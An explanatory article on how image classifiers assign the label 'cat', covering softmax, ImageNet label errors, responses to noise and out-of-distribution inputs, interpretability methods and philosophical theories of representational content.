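# What "cat" means to an image classifier, and whether it can learn that noise is not a cat

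## How a classifier comes to output "cat"

An image classifier is a computer program that scores an image against each label on a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" and "car". Engineers build one by running a neural network, which is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, on many photographs that people have already labelled. An automatic procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the numbers, changing them until the highest score usually falls on the right label. The finished classifier can score any grid of pixels of the right size. Nearly all such grids look like television static to a person, and the classifier still labels some of these "cat".

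### Pixels, logits and probabilities

The network's input is a list of numbers. A common image size is 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 150,528 numbers. If each number is a coordinate, the whole image is a single point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, called pixel space. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* illustrates this with a smaller grid of 50 by 50 grey pixels, which gives a space of 2,500 dimensions where each picture of a cat or a coffee cup is its own point. With 256 possible levels for each value, there are about 10^362,500 different 224-by-224 images, while the training photographs number in the millions at most.

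The network passes the coordinates through layers of simple arithmetic and ends with one raw score per label, the logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. To turn logits into probabilities, the classifier applies a formula named softmax. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit for label $j$ and $p_j$ is its probability. The table shows the calculation for two made-up images and a classifier with three labels.

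| | cat | dog | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat: logits | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| e to the power of the logit | 148.4 | 7.4 | 1.0 |
| Probability | 94.6% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| Random noise: logits | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| e to the power of the logit | 1.65 | 1.11 | 0.82 |
| Probability | 46.1% | 30.9% | 22.9% |

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its top label. Softmax does not guarantee that labels given 95% confidence are correct 95% of the time. A classifier is "calibrated" if its confidence matches how often it is correct, and many accurate classifiers are not calibrated.

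Training starts from random settings. For each labelled photograph, the procedure computes a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the photograph's label. The cat photograph in the table has a loss of 0.055 if it is labelled "cat" and 3.05 if it is labelled "dog". The procedure then moves each logit in the direction that reduces the loss. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, shows that the slope of the loss for each logit is its probability minus its target, which is 1 for the photograph's label and 0 for the others. If the cat photograph is labelled "cat", the procedure pushes the "cat" logit up in proportion to 0.054, the "dog" logit down in proportion to 0.047 and the "car" logit down in proportion to 0.006. It carries these pushes back through the layers to change every adjustable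 number, then moves on to the next photographs.

Once a network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying all its logits by a constant above 1 still lowers the loss. This pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing any image's predicted label, so training encourages extreme confidence on the images it uses.

Every point in pixel space has a largest logit (exact ties aside), so the labels divide the whole space between them. The points where a label has the largest logit make up that label's decision region. In a single-layer network the regions have flat sides, and further layers let the boundaries curve. Training only compares labels on the images it has. It pushes the boundary between "cat" and "dog" to somewhere between the cats and the dogs but doesn't put one on the far side of the cats, so the "cat" region need not close around the cat photographs.

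*Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017) illustrates the consequence in two dimensions. Confidence grows with distance from the boundary, so an unfamiliar point far out on the "cat" side gets "cat" with high confidence. In a single-layer classifier with two labels, the logarithm of the odds is proportional to that distance. If a point has a confidence of 90%, a point three times as far from the boundary has about 99.9%, whether or not any training image lies near it. Deep networks are not this regular, and real pixel values have limits, so the drawing shows how such errors can happen, but not how common they are.

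### The level that softmax discards

The classifier labeled the noise image in the table "cat" even though the logits for all three labels were weak. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that must sum to 100% across those labels. None of the labels means "none of these", so the classifier outputs the one with the highest logit.

The formula also discards the overall level of the logits, so only the gaps between them affect the output. Adding 100 to each logit of the cat photograph gives 105, 102 and 100. Every exponential grows by the same factor, which cancels in the division, and "cat" still gets 94.6%. An image with logits of −95, −98 and −100 also gets 94.6% for "cat".

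*ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026) describes this problem for programs that choose among text options, and the same mathematics applies to images. When all the options are equally bad, each gets an equal share of the probability, just as when all are equally good. When one is slightly less bad than the others, it can take most of the probability, because exponentials magnify small gaps between scores. A confidence cut-off would reject the noise image at 46% but not the image with scores of −95, −98 and −100.

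A standard measure of the level that softmax discards is log-sum-exp, the logarithm of the sum in softmax's denominator. It is 5.05 for the cat photograph and 1.27 for the noise. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues pointed out that this quantity can change without affecting the classifier's answers, and proposed training it to measure how probable the image itself is.

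In ordinary training, the probabilities and the targets each sum to one, so the pushes on the logits always sum to zero. The loss therefore never pushes their overall level up or down. Marín concludes that any method of rejecting inputs by this level relies on regularities that training happens to produce.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows two images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels. A trained network gave its top label a probability of 1.0 on the first image and 0.998 on the second. The top label was correct for the first image, but the correct label for the second ranked 27th. The log-sum-exp of the logits was 32.49 for the first image and 14.08 for the second, a large difference between two images with nearly identical top probabilities. The pair was chosen as an illustration,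 but this value also tended to fall across the whole test set as images got harder. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) reports higher average logits for correctly classified handwritten digits than for several kinds of misclassified input, including random noise.

The missing level reflects the fact that an ordinary classifier is a discriminative model. It is trained to estimate the probability of a label given an image, written p(y|x), but not how probable the image itself is. A generative model estimates how probable images are, either overall, p(x), or among images with a particular label, p(x|y).

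### The labels behind the word

The network learns about cats only from which photographs carry which labels. It is given no definition of a cat and no list of features such as whiskers. The label enters the loss only as a position on the list of labels. In the copy of the ImageNet photographs that Hugging Face distributes, for example, label 0 is the tench, a freshwater fish, and label 1 is the goldfish. As Dive into Deep Learning notes, the usual encoding puts every pair of labels at the same distance, so "tabby" is as far from "Persian cat" as from "sports car". Training also treats mislabeled photographs as correct, so labeling mistakes affect what the network learns "cat" to mean.

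Most research of this kind uses ImageNet. Its standard version, ImageNet-1k, dates from 2012 and has 1,000 classes, over a million training images and 50,000 validation images for measuring accuracy. None of the classes is simply "cat". There are five classes for domestic cats (tabby, tiger cat, Persian cat, Siamese cat and Egyptian cat) and separate classes for wild species such as the cougar and the tiger, but none for a plain black cat. When people say that an ImageNet classifier "sees a cat", they usually mean that one of the five domestic labels got the highest score.

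Two of the five classes, "tiger cat" and "tabby", are poorly defined. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) discusses them in a section called "The Cat Problem". ImageNet took its definitions from WordNet, a lexical database, which defines a tiger cat as "a cat having a striped coat" and a tabby as a cat with a grey or tawny coat mottled with black. Many cats fit both definitions. In everyday English, "tiger cat" also refers to small wild cats of Central and South America, and the tiger cat class includes images of some of these, along with a good number of tigers.

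To estimate the scale, Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to written descriptions, on the training images of the "tiger cat" class. It labelled 57.2% of them tabby, 23.8% tiger and only 6.9% tiger cat. These are the model's labels, not a count by eye, and the split between tabby and tiger cat depends as much on how the two classes are defined as on what the pictures show. The tiger figure is more reliable, because the same model recognised 99.2% of the images in the "tiger" class.

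This changes which probabilities the network is trained to output. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each label occurs on similar pictures. If the tigers in the two classes look alike and the classes are the same size, about one tiger photograph in five is labeled "tiger cat", and the ideal network, judged by its training labels, gives "tiger cat" a probability of about 19% when shown a tiger.

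The errors come from how the images were labeled. Software collected images by searching the web for a class name, and paid workers then checked them. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that workers saw a single proposed label and confirmed or denied that the image contained such an object, regardless of what else was in the picture. Workers checking for "tiger cat" were not offered "tiger" as an alternative. If the search engine returned something similar to the query, workers were likely to approve it.

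Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole validation set with seven annotators they had trained. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, a third of the images needed more than one label, and 3.8% of the images showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. They counted toys and drawings as examples of a class, but tagged them, so "tabby" covers at least one picture that is not of a living cat.

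The results suggest that networks learn the recurring mistakes in the old labels. EVA-02, a strong classifier trained on ImageNet, scored 91.4% on the corrected set, while GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model that also accepts images, scored 77.6%. But on the 2,763 images where the annotators found a single valid label and it contradicted the original one, GPT-5.4 agreed with the correction 46.1% of the time and EVA-02 only 35.6%. These images are hard for both systems, but difficulty alone does not explain why GPT-5.4 did better on them.

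Language models such as GPT-5.4 write free text and could in principle reply that a picture shows only static, but the usual tests rule this out. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) let several such models describe an image freely, then mapped each description to the nearest of 1,000 class names, so "static" would also become one of those names. Scoring does not reward abstention either. This study counted any answer as correct for images with no valid label, and Volkov and colleagues left such images out of the accuracy figures.

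### Four kinds of input outside the rule's home ground

Researchers use several kinds of image to study classifiers outside their training data, and results for one kind do not necessarily hold for another. The kinds differ in whether someone searched for the image to get a particular response from the classifier, and in whether a person can recognise anything in it.

| Input | How it comes about | What a person sees |
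|---|---|---|
| Random noise image | Pixel values drawn at random, with no search for a label | Static |
| Fooling image | A search for an image that gets some label with high confidence | Nothing recognisable as that label |
| Adversarial example | A small change to a recognisable image, chosen to make the classifier mislabel it | The original object |
| Out-of-distribution photograph | An ordinary picture of a kind absent from the training data | A recognisable thing, often one with no label on the list |

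Random noise is the plainest test of what a classifier does with no object in view, because no attacker has to design it. Some early measurements were much higher than the 46% in the worked example. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) reports an average top probability of 91% on random noise for a small network trained on handwritten digits. Two networks trained on small colour photographs, one with ten labels and one with a hundred, both averaged 77%. With a hundred labels, an even spread would have put 1% on each.

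Fooling images and adversarial examples both come from a search, usually one that follows the network's gradients to raise the score of a chosen label. A fooling image gets a label without showing any object that justifies it, while an adversarial example of a cat still shows the cat but gets the label "dog". Out-of-distribution photographs require no such search. Akhavan Attar and colleagues use the example of giving an ImageNet classifier a brain scan, which is a good picture of something that no label covers.

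Many papers count random noise as a kind of out-of-distribution input. The 2019 work on handwritten digits, for instance, put two types of random noise in that category along with photographs of objects and clothing. A single detection rate for "out-of-distribution images" can therefore average over noise and real photographs, which may not be equally hard to reject.

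## What represents a cat inside the network

An image classifier computes many intermediate numbers between the pixels and the logits. Each comes from a unit, also called a neuron, which adds up weighted outputs from the layer before it and usually replaces a negative total with zero. A unit's output for an image is called its activation. Researchers disagree about which of these numbers, or which combination, represents "cat".

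### From edges to a feature vector

InceptionV1, a classifier trained on ImageNet, has around 10,000 units according to the online journal Distill, few enough for a group of people to study one by one. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual units and found that those in the early layers respond to edges and curves. Some respond to fine detail on one side and smooth colour on the other, which helps to locate an object against a blurred background. Later units respond to floppy ears, wheels and whole dog heads. The team used the weights between units to trace a dog-head unit back to units for eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

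A cat photograph presumably takes a similar route, from outlines and stripes to eyes and paws to a head. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, warn that this account began as an assumption that a network could not solve such a hard task without building parts like whiskers and paws on the way. In their view, nobody had reliably shown that networks build such parts. There is better evidence for the general order from simple to complex. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared units in AlexNet, an older classifier, with human labels. Colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while more objects and parts appeared in the fifth.

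The last layer before the logits outputs the feature vector **h**, a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. These numbers are the only information about the image that the final step uses.

### "Cat" as a direction

The final step gives each label a list of weights **w**, as long as the feature vector, and a single number b called the bias. The logit is

$$z_{\text{cat}} = \mathbf{w}_{\text{cat}} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_{\text{cat}}$$

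where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose a classifier has only two features, the first strong in cat photographs and the second strong in dog photographs. Let the weights be (2, −1) for "cat", (0, 2) for "dog" and (−0.5, −0.5) for "car", with biases of 0, 0 and 2.

| Image | Feature vector | "cat" logit | "dog" logit | "car" logit | Top label |
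|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph | (3, 1) | 5 | 2 | 0 | cat, 94.6% |
| Dog photograph | (1, 3) | −1 | 6 | 0 | dog, 99.7% |
| Unfamiliar image | (12, 7) | 17 | 14 | −7.5 | cat, 95.3% |

For the cat photograph, the "cat" logit is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 + 0 = 5. It rises fastest when the feature vector moves along (2, −1), towards more of the first feature and less of the second, and in that sense "cat" is a direction in feature space.

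The network labels an image "cat" when the cat logit is the largest. If h₁ is the cat feature and h₂ is the dog feature, the cat logit exceeds the dog logit wherever h₁ is more than 1.5 times h₂, and it exceeds the car logit wherever 5h₁ − h₂ is more than 4. Together these conditions define a wedge with flat sides and no outer limit. The unfamiliar image has more than twice as much of the dog feature as the dog photograph, but it falls inside the wedge because it has even more of the cat feature.

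Softmax uses only the gaps between logits, so only differences between the labels' weights and biases affect the answer. The direction that separates "cat" from "dog" is (2, −3), and the direction that separates "cat" from "car" is (2.5, −0.5), so what counts as more cat-like depends on the other labels.

### Neural collapse

Engineers often continue training after a classifier labels every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens to the feature vectors in this stage. They trained three types of network on seven image collections, including ImageNet, and observed four changes that they named neural collapse:

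- The feature vectors of training images with the same label gather around their average, the class centre.
- The class centres move to equal distances from the overall average, with equal angles between all pairs, as wide as possible.
- Each label's weights come to point in the same direction as its class centre.
- The network comes to choose the label whose class centre is nearest to the feature vector.

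With C labels, the cosine of the angle between two centres approaches −1/(C − 1). The angle therefore approaches 120 degrees for three labels and just over 90 degrees for ImageNet's 1,000. A fully collapsed ImageNet network would space its class centres equally far apart, as the label encoding does, and would have no centre for cats in general.

The nearest-centre rule follows from the other changes. If μ is a class centre and all vectors start from the overall average, the squared distance from **h** to the centre is

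$$\|\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{h}\|^2 - 2\,\boldsymbol{\mu} \cdot \mathbf{h} + \|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2$$

The first term is the same for every label, and after collapse the last term is too, so the nearest centre is the one with the largest μ · **h**. The weights also point along the centres after collapse, so if the biases are equal, the nearest centre's label has the largest logit. The rule sets no maximum distance, so even when a feature vector is far from all the centres, the network outputs the label of the nearest one.

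Real networks only approach this pattern, to varying degrees, and collapse starts before the network has learned every training label, according to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024). The pattern also fits new images less well than training images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), a network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels, and its test images did not collapse as its training images did. In several of the paper's experiments, tighter clusters on the training images went with worse performance on new ones, whereas Papyan and colleagues saw accuracy on new images improve as collapse proceeded. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that later work has examined how the effect depends on the size of the network, the loss and the training procedure.

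Neural collapse concerns only the end of the network. Researchers have looked for the representation of a concept such as "cat" in four places, and the two-feature classifier provides a simple example of each.

| Candidate | In the two-feature classifier | How researchers study it |
|---|---|---|
| A single unit | The first feature | Find what activates it most, or compare it with human labels |
| A direction | (2, −1), or another weighted mix of the features | Fit a linear classifier to activations |
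| A set of sparse features | A few directions, from a long list, that add up to (3, 1) | Train a sparse autoencoder |
| The decision region | Every point in the "cat" wedge | Calculate it from the last layer's weights, or run the classifier on chosen images |

### Single units

The best-known single unit is the "cat neuron" from *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Stanford and Google, 2011). Their network learned to reconstruct unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos, so it was not a classifier. The researchers then ran it on 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other pictures from ImageNet. For each unit, they tried 20 activation cut-offs and kept the one that best separated the two groups. The best unit was right for 74.8% of the pictures, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no cat".

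The team chose the best unit using the same pictures that produced its score, which inflates the score. But the best unit in an untrained copy of the network, chosen the same way, reached only 66.0%, so training did make the unit sensitive to cat faces. The trained unit was still wrong about a quarter of the time. The cat faces also came from a different collection than the other pictures, so differences in framing may have raised its score.

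Le and colleagues also searched for the input that activates the unit most, and the result looked to them like a cat's face. This technique is called feature visualisation, or activation maximisation. A program typically starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel affects the unit, and changes the pixels step by step to raise the activation. Olah and colleagues study the resulting images alongside the photographs that activate a unit most. One unit in InceptionV1, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its visualisations contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no obvious common element. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic. They suspect that networks spread features across several units to fit in more features than they have units, which is called superposition.

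Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a visualisation can be unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs. They built a small circuit into InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or a visualisation in progress. The circuit makes a unit copy one original unit, such as one for feathers, when the input is a photograph, and a different one, such as one for doughnuts, when it is a visualisation. By altering the whole last layer in this way, they could make the visualisations of its units show any pattern they chose, including the Mona Lisa. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

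Few people would build such a circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. If a visualisation of the "cat" logit contains what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units as cat photographs do. They tested this across labels, layer by layer. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activations from photographs resembled those from their own label's visualisation about as little as they resembled those from photographs of something else, such as an aeroplane or a pizza. The similarity to the visualisation rose only in the last third.

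A visualisation approximates the input that produces a unit's strongest response, but that peak alone does not determine how the unit responds to other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, without strong extra knowledge about a unit, knowing where its response is highest and lowest does not guarantee that one can predict even whether its response to a new image will be closer to its maximum or its minimum. They recommend using visualisations alongside real images to form hypotheses, and other evidence to confirm them.

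Network Dissection depends less on the researcher's eye. Bau and colleagues assembled a collection of images called Broden, most of which have labels for individual pixels, so a single pixel can be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". For each unit, they marked the image areas that produced its strongest 0.5% of activations. They then divided the area where the marks and a concept overlapped by the total area covered by either, a ratio called intersection over union. A perfect match scores 1, and they called a unit a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04. If the marks and the cats each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough.

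They also compared single units with random mixtures of units. They took a layer of 256 units and replaced each with a random mixture of all of them. A matching change to the next layer can undo the mixing exactly, so the network still gives every image the same label as before. However, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Single units therefore match human concepts much better than random mixtures do, but a network can classify just as well with far fewer units that match concepts.

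Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, criticizes researchers for being vague about what it means to represent a concept and for offering anecdotes instead of testable hypotheses. He proposes two conditions for a part of the network to represent a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present (coactivation). It must also have the concept's functional role, so that removing or changing the part removes or changes the concept's contribution to the prediction.

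He finds that single units do poorly on both. The best examples in Network Dissection reached an intersection over union of only about 0.3. As many as 37 units in one network matched "aeroplane", so the concept was not confined to a single unit. In a follow-up study by some of the same researchers, removing units reduced performance on the affected class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben takes the small losses as evidence against representation in single units. They are compatible with a representation shared among many units, in which the remaining units compensate for the loss of any one.

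### Directions learned from examples

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to find directions that combine many units. To find one for stripes, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, runs both through the network, and records the activations in one layer. A linear classifier then places a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The arrow at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector, **v**.

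Kim and colleagues use the vector to test whether stripes matter for the label "zebra". For each zebra photograph, they calculate whether a tiny step along **v** would raise the "zebra" logit. If **a** is the list of activations in the layer, the slope is

$$S = \nabla z_{\text{zebra}}(\mathbf{a}) \cdot \mathbf{v}$$

and the final score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. This goes beyond coactivation, because it measures an effect on the output. Freiesleben accepts it as evidence that networks learn some human concepts.

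The score depends only on whether the "cat" logit rises, not on how the other logits change. In the two-feature classifier, a step along the direction (0.8, 0.6) raises the "cat" logit by 1.0 and the "dog" logit by 1.2. Every cat photograph would count in the concept's favour, so the score would be 1, the maximum, even though the step makes "cat" less likely relative to "dog".

A linear classifier also produces a vector for a meaningless collection of pictures. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random photographs and keep only concepts whose scores consistently differ from 0.5. Repetition does not remove bias in the concept photographs themselves. Freiesleben gives the example of a collection where basketballs are the only orange objects, so the "basketball" vector may really represent "orange". When Kim and colleagues used a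 "CEO" vector to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties CEOs wear. Similarly, a "cat" vector learned from photographs of cats on sofas could partly represent sofas.

### Sparse features

A concept activation vector requires someone to name the concept first. Sparse autoencoders produce candidate directions without a list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of directions from a long list:

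$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_k z_k \mathbf{d}_k$$

Here **b** is a fixed offset, the **d**'s are the directions, and each z is the strength of one direction in the current image. Most strengths are zero. The approach relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks use such directions to encode concepts people would recognise. A cat photograph might then become a short list of concepts, such as fur, whiskers and pointed ears. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active directions, but not meanings that a person can understand.

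Some recent results are encouraging. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, recovered up to 87.8% of medical image models' performance on downstream tasks using only ten sparse features. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that several features in an aircraft classifier matched recognisable aircraft structures, though some features remained polysemantic. Sharma also suppressed selected features and measured the change in the logits to test their functional role.

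*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse features with human labels for attributes in bird photographs and objects in everyday scenes. A group of up to three features matched a label better than the best single feature did. The researchers suggest that a concept such as "striped belly" may split into one feature for stripes and another for the belly. A linear classifier trained on the original activations still did much better than these groups, so the activations contained information that the sparse features had not separated out.

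The same researchers made pairs of images that differed in one respect, such as a bird with a plain breast and the same bird with a spotted one, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off. For one common type of autoencoder, longer lists of directions gave features that matched bird photographs better but responded less well to the edits. A feature can respond to something that usually accompanies a concept, so that it matches the concept in ordinary photographs but fails to respond when only the concept changes.

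Measures of how understandable the features are also have problems. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores each feature by how similar its top images are, and reports that longer lists contain more features with a single meaning. Klotz and colleagues found that the average of this score over all features barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones, though they note that the score was not designed for rating a whole autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained and random autoencoders using the images that activate their features. Some trained features had clearer meanings, but many remained ambiguous in two of the four layers.

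*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a written explanation of a feature predicts its activations. A language model read captions of image patches along with the feature's activations, explained what the feature responds to, and used that explanation to predict the activations on other images. The autoencoders reproduced 89% to 99% of the variation in the original activations, but the average correlation between predicted and actual feature activations was never above 0.43. Captions lose visual detail, so the features may be somewhat clearer than this suggests, but accurate reconstruction is still weak evidence that someone has found the network's concept of a cat. The usual measures of interpretability also mostly failed to agree.

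### The whole decision region

By definition, the decision region accounts for every "cat" answer. It stays the same when researchers describe a layer in different terms, as in the experiment that mixed the units without changing any labels. But it includes mistakes as well as cats. If a raccoon falls inside the region, calling the result a misrepresentation requires some further reason to say the region means "cat".

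The last layer's weights give the region's exact boundaries in feature space. In pixel space, the earlier layers make those boundaries too complicated to write down usefully, and nobody can map them by running the classifier on every possible image. The goal of training does not settle where they lie either because, as Freiesleben points out, the best possible predictor is defined only for inputs that have some chance of occurring. Two classifiers could therefore agree on every photograph and disagree about almost everything else in pixel space.

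### Why tests on photographs are not enough

Evidence about what a unit detects comes mainly from photographs. Le and colleagues tested the cat neuron on cat faces and ImageNet pictures, and Bau and colleagues matched units to objects and textures in Broden. These tests measure how well a unit separates cats from other things people photograph, but not how it responds to static or a nearly blank image.

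A unit adds up patterns from the layer before it, and any input with enough of those patterns will activate it. If a certain mixture of contrasts and textures appeared in every photograph of a cat and in no others, a unit that detects the mixture would get the same score on every photograph as a unit that detects cats. Telling them apart would require an image that contains the mixture without a cat, or a cat without the mixture.

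Geirhos and colleagues made the difference extreme by adding components to a ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. These components stayed at zero for natural images but responded strongly to visualisations. This made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical, without changing the network's accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs. The design worked because visualisations usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does. So even in an unaltered network, the inputs that activate a "cat" unit most are usually not photographs of cats.

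Olah and colleagues tested their curve detectors on photographs and on drawn curves of different shapes and angles. They concede that their evidence does not fully exclude other triggers, but they expect any others to be rare or to cause weaker activations. An input that is rare among the images researchers examine can still be common in pixel space, where photographs are a tiny minority.

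## What it takes for the network to mean "cat"

If a classifier labels a photograph of a raccoon "cat", most people would call that a mistake. The decision region alone gives no grounds for saying so. For the answer to be wrong, something must make it true that the network's "cat" state stands for cats, and not for everything that produces it. (The "cat" state is whatever in the network leads to the answer "cat", such as a feature vector far along the "cat" direction.)

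Philosophers have long asked the same question about brains, and they use the word "content" for what a brain state is about. If a state with the content "a cat is present" occurs when there is no cat, it misrepresents the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers often hold that a state must be able to misrepresent to count as a representation. Many also want to explain content by natural facts, such as causes and history, without relying on an outside interpreter.

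### The disjunction problem

The simplest theory is that a state means whatever reliably causes it. In an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, someone looks out of a window at night and takes a cow for a horse. If cows at night reliably cause this person's "horse" state, then on the simple theory the state means "horse, or cow at night". The animal is a cow at night, so the person has made no mistake. Every other error disappears in the same way, because anything that causes the state becomes part of its meaning. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because a statement of the form "A or B" is a disjunction.

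The argument carries over to an image classifier:

1. A state means whatever reliably causes it.
2. Some noise images reliably cause the "cat" state.
3. So the state means "cat or such noise", and labelling the noise "cat" is no mistake.

The claim about noise is hard to dispute, because a trained classifier is a fixed calculation, so a noise image that falls in the "cat" region gets the label "cat" on every run. The claim that a state means whatever reliably causes it is weaker, and it faces a problem even when the classifier makes no errors. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that many things lie on the causal path from an animal to an internal state, including the light the animal reflects. Reliable causation alone doesn't determine whether a "cat" state means the cat or the pattern of pixels that the cat leaves in a photograph.

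Philosophers have therefore looked for a narrower condition that picks out the right cause. Four cases show how their proposals differ:

- A classifier labels a photograph of a raccoon "cat".
- A tiger photograph carries the label "tiger cat" in the training set, as many do in ImageNet, and the trained network gives it that label.
- A random noise image falls in the "cat" region.
- A faulty disk happens to fill with exactly the weights of a trained cat classifier, though nobody trained it. This chance copy is a version of Swampman, a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson (1987) in which particles collide by accident and form a perfect replica of him.

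### Indicators with a function

Fred Dretske began with a strict notion of indication, under which a state indicates a condition if the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs in normal background circumstances. Indication can't be wrong, because a state that occurs without the condition doesn't indicate it. To allow for error, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, since things can fail to perform their functions. In his later work, a state gets this function through learning, which puts the state in control of behaviour because of what the state indicated.

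This gives a natural explanation of why labeling a raccoon "cat" is an error. Training gave the "cat" state control of the output because the state occurred with cats in the training photographs, so its function is to indicate cats. The state fails to perform that function when a raccoon produces it. Labeling the noise image "cat" is an error for the same reason. The chance copy's state has no content because the copy never learned anything.

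Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that Dretske's theory faces a dilemma. If indication requires a perfect correlation during learning, almost nothing qualifies, because real learners make mistakes. If a weaker correlation is enough, the same state will correlate to some degree with many things, and the theory gives no good way to choose among them. A bird's feeding response, for example, might correlate with houseflies, with prey in general and with small dark specks.

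An image classifier can meet the strict standard, but this doesn't help it mean "cat". If engineers train a network until its output matches the label on every training image, its "tiger cat" state correlates perfectly with the label "tiger cat", which also covers the mislabelled tigers. The state correlates just as perfectly with whatever pixel patterns the network uses to assign the label.

Dretske recognised a similar difficulty in some ocean bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that guide them down to oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. The magnets may then have misrepresented where the sediment is, or correctly indicated the local magnetic field. In 1986 Dretske answered that a creature has definite content only if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, so that no fixed list of nearer signals could be what it represents.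 He later seems to have dropped this as a general requirement. A classifier with frozen weights wouldn't meet it, because its "cat" region is such a list.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution is called asymmetric dependence. He observed that errors depend on correct uses, but not the reverse. If horses stopped causing the "horse" state, cows at night would stop causing it too, but horses would still cause it even if cows at night did not. On this theory, the state means the cause on which the others depend. Only present causal connections count, not functions or learning, so the chance copy means whatever the trained network means.

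The raccoon seems to fit this account. It presumably gets the label "cat" because it shares fur and pointed ears with cats. Further training could break the link from raccoons to "cat" without breaking the one from cats, but a network that stopped responding to cats' fur and ears would probably stop responding to the raccoon's too. The mislabelled tiger is different because training taught the network to answer "tiger cat" to both tigers and striped domestic cats, and either link could survive without the other. The state therefore means both, and answering "tiger cat" to a tiger is not an error.

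For the noise image, the result depends on which change one imagines. If an engineer deleted the units that respond to fur and ears, cat photographs might stop producing the "cat" state while the noise still produced it through some other mixture of weak patterns. In that case, the noise's effect doesn't depend on the cats' effect. If the training set had contained no cats, the noise would presumably not have been labelled "cat" either, but Fodor's theory leaves out the network's history.

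A more general problem is that cats affect a classifier only through pixels. A cat photograph produces the "cat" state because it contains certain patterns, and those patterns would produce the state even without a cat. Asymmetric dependence therefore seems to imply that the state means the patterns, not cats, in which case classifying the raccoon or the noise as "cat" is not an error.

### Training in the place of natural selection

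Teleosemantics is a family of theories that base content on biological function. The best-known version is by the philosopher Ruth Millikan. The function of the heart is to pump blood, because pumping blood helped ancestral animals survive and pass on their hearts. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise doesn't explain why animals have them. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, so a function is a standard that a thing can fail to meet.

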